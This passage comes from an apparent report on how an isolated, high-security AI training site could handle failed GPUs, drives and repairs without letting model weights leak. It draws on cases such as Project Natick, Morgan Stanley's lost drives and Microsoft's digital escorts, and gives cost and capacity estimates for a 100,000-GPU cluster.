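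These laboratories differ from a private AI company mainly in having access to government vetting. The company cannot grant a Q clearance, and its vendor may have few engineers who already hold one.

### Isolated government clouds

Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions, disconnected from the internet, for secret and top-secret US government work. Most of their public hardware procedures apply to the whole company. Amazon states that it decommissions storage media using techniques from NIST's guidelines, and that media that held customer data stay under its control until they are decommissioned. Microsoft's policy is to erase drives by NIST's methods and physically destroy those it cannot erase.

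The companies' secret regions show that a commercial company can run isolated data centers for years, but there appears to be no public account of how either company repairs servers inside them, how many outside engineers enter, or what happens to a failed GPU. Cloud companies design many of their own servers, so they depend less on an outside vendor than a buyer of DGX systems does.

A more useful precedent is Outposts, Amazon servers and racks installed on a customer's premises. They encrypt stored data using a small removable device called the Nitro Security Key. Before returning the hardware to Amazon, the customer removes and destroys the device, which makes the data left on the drives unreadable. An AI operator could ask a server maker for the same feature, which would work even when the rest of the machine has failed.

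### Microsoft's sealed data center under the sea

A site could avoid all repair traffic by never opening the hall. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick. In 2018, it lowered a steel cylinder with 12 racks and 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air, and nobody could enter it until Microsoft raised it in 2020, a little over two years later.

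Six of 855 servers under the sea failed, compared with eight of 135 in a control group on land. Microsoft has not explained why it counted 855 underwater servers rather than all 864. It based its statement that the underwater servers were eight times as reliable on these failure rates, 0.7% and 5.9%. With only 14 failures in total, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

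Microsoft's team suggested that the main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen and humidity do, and the absence of technicians who might bump the equipment. The trial could not separate these effects, because the cylinder differed from the land site in both respects, and probably also in temperature stability. If the absence of technicians was an important cause, each repair visit creates some later repair work, and an isolated site would gain reliability as well as security by grouping its repairs into fewer visits.

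Natick's failure rates are a poor guide to those of an AI cluster. The land servers failed at about 2.8% a year, while IBM's figure for AI servers was 2–5% a month. Natick's whole cylinder drew about 240 kilowatts, only twice as much as a single DGX GB200 rack. Liquid-cooled accelerators run much hotter than Natick's servers, carry HBM stacks that wear out in their own ways, and depend on pumps, hoses and seals that those servers did not have. Sealing a hall can't prevent a leak inside a rack, and nobody would be there to stop it.

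A failed server also matters more in synchronous training than it did in Natick, where the servers could work independently. Microsoft has since ended the project. The company called it a success as research but said in 2024 that it was not building underwater data centers.

### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

An organization can lose control of retired equipment without any attacker. In 2016, the American bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centers and hired a moving company to remove the equipment. According to a 2022 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the moving company had no experience in destroying data. It sold thousands of the bank's devices to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them.

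The bank learned of this in 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives online and could read the data. The bank recovered some of the devices, but not the vast majority. While separately replacing equipment at local offices, it checked its records against the equipment it had and found that 42 servers were missing. Those servers had an encryption feature, but the bank had left it off for years.

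The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020. It found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks of using subcontractors or kept an adequate inventory of the data on the devices. The SEC added a $35 million penalty, which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Two of these failures could easily happen at an isolated site. A vendor that receives a failed tray may pass it to a repair depot or recycler that the site has never heard of, as the moving company did. Drives may also hold unencrypted data because nobody switched encryption on, or because technicians forgot to switch it back on after replacing a drive.

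In other respects the case is less alarming, because Morgan Stanley was clearing out whole data centers through ordinary commercial channels, while an isolated site would release a few parts a day through a guarded gate. But a state that wanted model weights would be far more dangerous than a careless mover, and it would leave fewer traces. Morgan Stanley learned of the auctioned drives only because a buyer wrote to it, which a spy would not do.

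### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems that Microsoft ran for the US Defense Department. The department's rules kept foreign engineers from handling sensitive data themselves, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances. An engineer described the work and supplied the commands, and an escort entered them into the government system.

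Many escorts were far less skilled than the engineers they supervised. ProPublica found that some were former soldiers with little coding experience who were paid barely above the minimum wage. One escort admitted they could not really tell whether the engineers' work was malicious.

Microsoft responded that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training. Within days, it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced the end of the practice, a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the program and a separate investigation by the department.

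The case is evidence of a weak control, but ProPublica did not report any confirmed theft or sabotage through the program. It is still the best public example of an escort system that met its formal requirements, at least by Microsoft's account, although the escorts could not judge the work.

An isolated site could repeat the mistake if its technicians followed a vendor engineer's instructions without understanding them or checking them against a written procedure.

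A hardware swap is easier to supervise than a software change in one respect, because an escort can see which part came out and which went in. But the commands an engineer requests during diagnosis are as hard to judge as those in Microsoft's program.

### Repair of banned NVIDIA GPUs in China

Failed accelerators are also worth money. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen, China, were repairing NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs, which the US barred from export to China in 2022. NVIDIA could not officially support these GPUs there, so their owners had to go elsewhere for repairs.

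One company told Reuters that it repaired up to 500 of NVIDIA's AI chips a month and tested them in a room with 256 servers set up to imitate customers' data centers. Another said it repaired up to 200 a month, and it charged about 10% of a GPU's original price. The work included testing software, diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. NVIDIA replied that only NVIDIA and its approved partners could provide the service customers need, and that using restricted products without approved support made no technical or economic sense.

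The repairers reported these volumes themselves, and nobody knows how many such GPUs are in China, so the volumes can't be converted into a failure rate. They suggest that skilled technicians can repair many failed GPUs without the manufacturer. If an isolated site replaced 3–9% of its GPUs a year, it would remove 250 to 750 a month, which is similar to what the larger company claims to handle. A repair workshop inside the boundary is therefore conceivable, and it would reduce the number of GPUs leaving the site and the number of new ones coming in. However, the site would need NVIDIA's agreement to keep its warranty, and it would lack the used boards that repairers in Shenzhen can presumably take parts from.

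The same trade gives people with no interest in AI models a reason to steal from the site. A written-off GPU may need only a modest repair before someone can sell it, and a storeroom with several hundred of them would tempt an ordinary thief. Reuters did not trace the repaired GPUs to data center thefts or warranty returns, so the risk is inferred from their value. The risk is still a good reason to guard failed GPUs as closely as new ones until staff have destroyed them.

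## Estimates for a 100,000-accelerator site: parts, escorts and the cost of each repair policy

How closely a site can control its repairs depends on how many it has to make. The estimates here are for a site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. No operator has published repair records for a cluster that large, so the estimates scale up data from smaller clusters and fill the gaps with guesses. Some inputs are measured (someone counted them), some are sourced (someone published them as an estimate or a price), and the rest are assumed, so each result is only as reliable as its least reliable input.

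### Failed parts per day

| Basis | Published rate | Interruptions a day at this site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 29 | Measured, then scaled up |
| Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 | Measured, then scaled up |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 | Sourced |

Failure rates at other clusters give similar estimates for 100,000 accelerators. The 17 failures that Lablup recorded on 63 servers scale to 61 a day, and the rates that Kokolis and colleagues measured on two Meta research clusters scale to 29 and 81 a day.

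The share of interruptions that end with a new part is much less certain. The table applies three possible shares.

| Share that needs a part | At 29 a day | At 47 a day | At 80 a day | Status of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 8 | Assumed, from an ambiguous figure for Alibaba's cloud |
| 32% | 9 | 15 | 25 | Measured causes, assumed replacements |
| 77% | 22 | 37 | 62 | Measured at ByteDance, as an upper limit |

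The 77% excludes only the 22.7% of ByteDance's failures that Kim and colleagues class as restartable, so it includes failures that needed only a reset. The 32% comes from Meta's 32,000-GPU job, where Salpekar and colleagues attributed 214 of 678 interruptions to the GPU or its memory. Using this figure means assuming that each of the 214 led to a new GPU and leaving out all other parts.

Some evidence supports the lower shares. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had an error code, and for all ten NVIDIA recommended restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Wen and colleagues report that many faults at Google disappear once a technician reseats a single part. When several GPUs go missing from a server at once, their system recommends repairing the PCIe connection in 76% of cases and the GPUs in less than 9%.

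Other evidence supports a higher share. Lablup reproduces figures from Minder, a fault-detection system at ByteDance, in which hardware inside a server accounts for 55.8% of failures. Most of those failures were memory errors, though, which a GPU often survives. On balance, 32% seems the most reasonable share for planning.

Yearly rates provide a cross-check. If every Llama 3 interruption attributed to a GPU or its HBM had led to a replacement, 9% of GPUs would need replacing each year, or about 25 a day at this site. That is probably too high, because it counts repeat interruptions from the same GPU separately and includes GPUs that recover after a reset. Delta's measured rates of 0.4–0.8% would mean only one or two replacements a day, but its GPUs were less busy, so the true number for a training site is probably between these estimates.

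The next table adds the other parts.

| Part | Replaced per day | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1–25 | 0.4–9% a year | Low end measured, high end assumed |
| Drive | 3 | 1% of 125,000 a year | Sourced |
| Host memory module | 1 | 0.06% of 400,000 a year | Assumes one module per fault |
| Switch, cable or transceiver | 2–4 | Network interruptions in Meta's two logs | Assumes one part per interruption |
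| Power supply | 2 | 1% of 75,000 a year | Assumed |
| Total | 9–35 | | |

A central estimate is about 20 parts a day, nine of them GPUs. *ReviveMoE* cites a hardware failure rate at IBM of 2–5% a month, which is consistent with this estimate, as it would mean 8 to 21 broken servers a day at a site of this size.

Three drives a day is not many, but drives are the parts most likely to hold weights, and storage servers add more of them. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a cluster called Blue Vela, where training jobs write checkpoints to storage units with 48 drives of 30 TB each. Each drive could hold seven copies of a 4 TB model. Blue Vela's network can take up to 32 of these units, or 1,536 drives. At a 1% annual failure rate, about 15 would fail each year, so a senior officer could easily accompany each one to the shredder.

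### Escort hours

A site that expects 20 repairs a day needs enough staff for more than 20, because some repairs fail and some days bring more failures than average. Suppose it plans for 50 repairs a day, each taking two hours with two escorts present. That makes 200 escort hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts, every day. If each person works 220 shifts a year, the site needs just over 40 escorts. All of these inputs are assumed, and changing them would change the number of escorts considerably.

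| Case | Repairs a day | Hours each | Escort hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning case | 50 | 2 | 200 | 25 |
| Central estimate | 20 | 2 | 80 | 10 |
| Few failures, quick swaps | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2–3 |
| A third of the 50 need a second visit | 67 | 2 | 267 | 33 |
| Slow repairs | 50 | 4 | 400 | 50 |
| Vendor engineer for one repair in five | 10 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

Second visits are likely because an engineer is unlikely to stay for the test results. At Google, the tests after each repair attempt take many hours, and the wait for a technician is even longer. Cases that are hard to diagnose also add time. Wen and colleagues' system could not diagnose about 6% of H100 cases, which would be three of the 50 repairs. If each took eight hours instead of two, the daily total would rise by 36 hours.

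Better automation would reduce the number of technician visits. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a large training cluster in which software repairs 80% of failed servers without a technician. At that rate, this site would need 6 to 16 manual repairs a day. The 80% is hypothetical, and the simulation also assumes that four in ten automated repairs do not fix the fault, so some servers would soon need repair again.

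The two-person rule requires two vetted people to be present for a repair, whether they do the work themselves or escort a vendor's engineer. In the planning case, the site's staff would work 200 hours a day on repairs or escorts either way, and using a vendor would add 100 hours a day of its engineers' time.

At an assumed $100 an hour, 200 hours a day cost a modest $7.3 million a year. Finding 40 people who are both technically competent and vetted for a hall that holds model weights will be harder than paying them.

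### Leaving dead servers in place

The site could also let broken servers accumulate and repair them in batches, a policy called failing in place. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server keep working for the year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. If one failed GPU takes its whole server out of use, more than half of the servers would be down after a year without repairs. With monthly repairs, about 6% would be down just before each round of repairs and roughly 3% on average.

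The table repeats the calculation for 3.3% a year, or nine GPUs a day, and for Delta's 0.8%. It shows the share of servers down just before repair, with the average in brackets.

| Repair interval | 9% of GPUs a year | 3.3% a year | 0.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 1.4% (0.7%) | 0.5% (0.3%) | 0.1% (0.1%) |
| Month | 6.1% (3.1%) | 2.2% (1.1%) | 0.5% (0.3%) |
| Quarter | 17% (9%) | 6.5% (3.3%) | 1.6% (0.8%) |
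| No repair for a year | 53% (30%) | 24% (12%) | 6% (3%) |

These figures leave out servers that fail for other reasons. They also depend heavily on the assumption that one dead GPU disables a server. If the other seven GPUs could keep training, the site would lose only 9% of its capacity in a year without repairs, even at the highest rate.

In a liquid-cooled rack, the effect could be somewhat better or much worse, depending on how many GPUs one failure disables. If a dead GPU disables only its tray of four, 69% of trays would still be working after a year at the 9% rate. If the software needs all 72 GPUs in the rack, 43% of racks would be out of use after a month. An operator who wants to fail in place has to check before buying the racks that its software can run with some trays missing.

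Sealed and remote data centers face the same problem in an extreme form. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) accepts the low failure rate of Microsoft's Project Natick but warns that over two years or more, unrepaired failures could compound and leave an underwater site performing worse than an equivalent one on land. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates the share of machines out of service, when failures are rare, as the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. At 25 failures a day, a two-day repair keeps 50 of the 12,500 servers out of service and a two-week repair keeps 350. The paper adds that faster repair helps little once the spares have run out. An isolated site that quarantines new parts should therefore buy a larger stock of spares before it tries to speed up the swaps.

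Chips could also be designed to fail more gradually. *Oobleck* (2025) models accelerators that lose some performance with each fault and stop working only after the third. At fault rates where a data center would replace more than 50 conventional chips, it would replace fewer than one of these on average. This is a model of a proposed design, so a site ordering GPUs today can't count on it.

### Training that continues after a failure

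Delay is affordable only if a broken server does not hold up the rest of the cluster. Meta's method of training in separate groups, called Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), makes this possible. In their test with 98,304 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues used 12 groups, or replicas, of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own share of the training data. The system handles a failure as follows:

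- The other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for the missing gradients. They then drop the failed replica, retry the step if necessary and continue as a group of 11.
- The failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts while the others keep training.
- At the start of a later step, it copies the current state of the model from healthy replicas. They train on new data in the meantime.
- At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the same combined gradient as the others, so all 12 replicas end up with identical weights.

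Restoring a replica still takes ten minutes, but the whole cluster stalls for only three of them. In each 18-minute interval between failures, all 12 replicas train for eight minutes and 11 of them train for another seven. The productive share is (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%, compared with 44% for a conventional restart. The printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but the result is correct.

The three-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the only full-scale test, the system took about three minutes to deal with the failure and lost another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The researchers traced 90 seconds of this to a bug and a feature that smooths power consumption, and found fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stall, productive time would be 72%. The benefit is also smaller if failures are rarer. At one failure every 50 minutes, FT-HSDP would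 raise productive time from 80% to 93%.

For an isolated site, the main benefit is that a shortage of spares no longer stops training. If no replacement server is available, the site loses one replica, or about 8% of its capacity. Twelve replicas of this size leave 212 of the 12,500 servers as standbys, enough for eight days at 25 dead servers a day, or 23 days at nine a day. When the standbys run out, the operator could break up one replica and use its remaining 1,023 servers as spares, which would last another 41 or 114 days at those rates.

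This is optimistic in two ways. Meta keeps each replica within one building because links between buildings are slow, so a spare in the wrong building is of limited use. The evidence on model quality also covers only short absences. In tests with 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once for up to 4,000 steps and saw no lasting harm. At 20 seconds a step, that is 22 hours. Their system also makes each replica finish its own share of the data, so one that was missing for a month would be far behind. The operator would have to redistribute its data, which Salpekar and colleagues mention but have not built.

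#### Whether failures limit the size of a cluster

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the scale of AI training. Its model balances the time spent saving checkpoints against the work lost in a failure. If saving takes c seconds, the time between checkpoints is t, and the cluster fails at rate r, the share of time lost is:

c/t + r × t/2

The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/r). For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates a 2.5-second save every four minutes and a loss of 2.1%. At 100,000 GPUs, the same formula gives a save every 95 seconds and a loss of about 5%. With this method, failures would become critical only at around 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if GPUs keep copies of each other's state in memory. Keeping checkpoints in memory would also suit an isolated site, because fewer weights would reach the drives. The site would still need some copies on permanent storage in case of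 a power cut.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart the job. At Epoch AI's failure rate, this site would have 48 failures a day, and 48 ten-minute restarts would take a third of the day. Smaller operators take even longer to restart. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Epoch AI's conclusion is still plausible for an operator with fast recovery software, but fast checkpoints alone are not enough to support it.

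It also assumes a steady supply of replacements. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs needs 480 idle servers if replacing a failed one takes a day, which scales down to 48 at this site. It says a delay of several days would reduce performance by less than 1%, but by its own numbers the loss stays below 1% only for delays of up to about two and a half days. A week's delay would idle 2.7% of the servers, and a 30-day wait for parts to clear quarantine would idle 11.5% if the site had no other stock.

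Pattabiraman and colleagues also found that repair speed matters little as long as spares are available. When they varied manual repair time from one to three days, training time hardly changed. Training time depended mainly on how quickly the job recovered and how long it waited to take a server from another job. They conclude that a job needing 4,096 servers should have a pool of 4,160, or 1.6% more. The same margin at this site would be about 195 extra servers. Their inputs are hypothetical but conservative, since random faults alone stop the simulated job at more than twice the Llama 3 rate. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance bases its number of standby machines on the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures. An isolated site could do the same, but it should count the failures during its full resupply time, which may be weeks.

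### Four policies compared

The site can return failed GPUs after sanitizing them, keep and destroy them, repair them inside the perimeter with resident vetted staff, or leave them in place and replace them in monthly batches. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- A GPU costs $30,000. Large buyers negotiate their prices privately.
- An hour of GPU time is worth $2, so the whole cluster produces $1.75 billion of computing a year.
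- Under the first three policies, a broken server waits two days for repair.
- A repair workshop employs 40 people at $250,000 each and restores a quarter of the failed GPUs. The site destroys the rest.

The main figures are for nine failed GPUs a day, or 3.3% a year. The ranges run from 0.8% to 9% a year.

| Policy | Extra cost per year | Average capacity lost | Failed GPUs leaving per year | New GPUs entering per year |
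|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return after sanitization | Small, as the vendor supplies replacements | 0.3% | 3,300 (800–9,000) | 3,300 (800–9,000) |
| Keep and destroy | $99 million ($24–270 million) | 0.3% | None | 3,300 (800–9,000) |
| Repair inside | $84 million ($28–213 million) | 0.3% | None | 2,475 (600–6,750) |
| Fail in place, repair monthly, then destroy | $118 million ($29–324 million) | 1.1% (0.3–3.1%) | None | 3,300 (800–9,000), in 12 deliveries |

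Returning GPUs to the vendor is by far the cheapest policy, but it sends thousands of boards a year, with their flash chips and any hidden storage, to depots and subcontractors the site can't inspect.

Destroying GPUs ends that outflow but costs $99 million a year. Epoch AI expects the cost of training a frontier model to exceed $1 billion by 2027. If a theft cost the developer $1 billion, destruction would pay off only if it lowered the annual chance of theft by about ten percentage points. A reduction that large is hard to believe when the GPUs have already lost the contents of their memory. The argument for destroying them therefore depends on the harm that stolen weights could do to others, which may be far greater than the developer's loss. Destroying drives is much easier to justify. At an assumed $1,000 each, destroying 1,250 drives a year costs $1.25 million, which pays off if it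 lowers the annual chance of theft by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The site also loses the vendor's failure analysis when it keeps the parts. If a defect therefore went unnoticed for longer and caused 10% more failures, the additional GPUs would cost about $10 million a year at the central rate. That figure is a guess, but the loss is probably small compared with the price of the destroyed GPUs. The site could avoid part of this loss by letting a vendor's specialist examine failed boards in a room inside the perimeter, away from the cluster.

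A repair workshop is the only policy that would reduce the number of new GPUs entering the site, but how much it could save is uncertain. The example assumes that only a quarter of failed GPUs are repairable, because most of the GPU interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from HBM, which technicians can't replace separately. The workshop would also give a small group of insiders the tools and time to alter hardware, so the site would need to test repaired boards as strictly as new ones.

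Monthly repair reduces the number of visits but not the number of repairs. At nine GPU swaps a day, each monthly batch has about 270. If each swap takes two hours and needs two escorts, a batch takes 1,080 escort hours, so the site would need 27 escorts for a full week every month. The security advantage is that the operator can prepare for each visit. Meta's test cluster spread its 12 replicas over four buildings, and an operator with the same layout could shut down one building a day for four days, wait for all its memory to clear, and then bring in the engineers. Uncleared engineers would then never work next to a running server, but the site would lose the equivalent of one full day of training a month, or about 3%.

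### Assumptions that change the ranking

With the assumed staff costs, a workshop that repairs a quarter of failed GPUs is cheaper than destroying them all only if more than about 1.3% of the site's GPUs fail each year. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.8%, the workshop would lose money, though a site might still want one to reduce the number of new parts it has to check.

The cheapest way to keep failed GPUs depends on whether the vendor sells single GPUs as replacements or only whole trays of eight. At the reseller's price of about $103,000 per server, and assuming that this covers five years, NVIDIA's comprehensive retention service would cost this site $258 million a year, enough to buy 8,600 GPUs. At that price, the contract costs more than buying single replacements unless almost 9% of GPUs fail each year. If the vendor sells only whole trays, at $240,000 each, the contract becomes cheaper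 at an annual failure rate of about 1.1%. A buyer of this size would expect a discount on either option, and should ask for prices on both before signing.

The value of a repair depends on how much equipment one failed GPU disables. If it disables a whole server, a $30,000 replacement restores $140,000 of computing a year and pays for itself in 78 days. If the other seven GPUs keep working, the replacement restores only $17,500 a year and takes 1.7 years to pay for itself. An operator who planned to replace the cluster within two years might then reasonably leave most failed GPUs unreplaced. Even if every failed GPU disables a server, the site can stop buying replacements about two and a half months before it retires the cluster.
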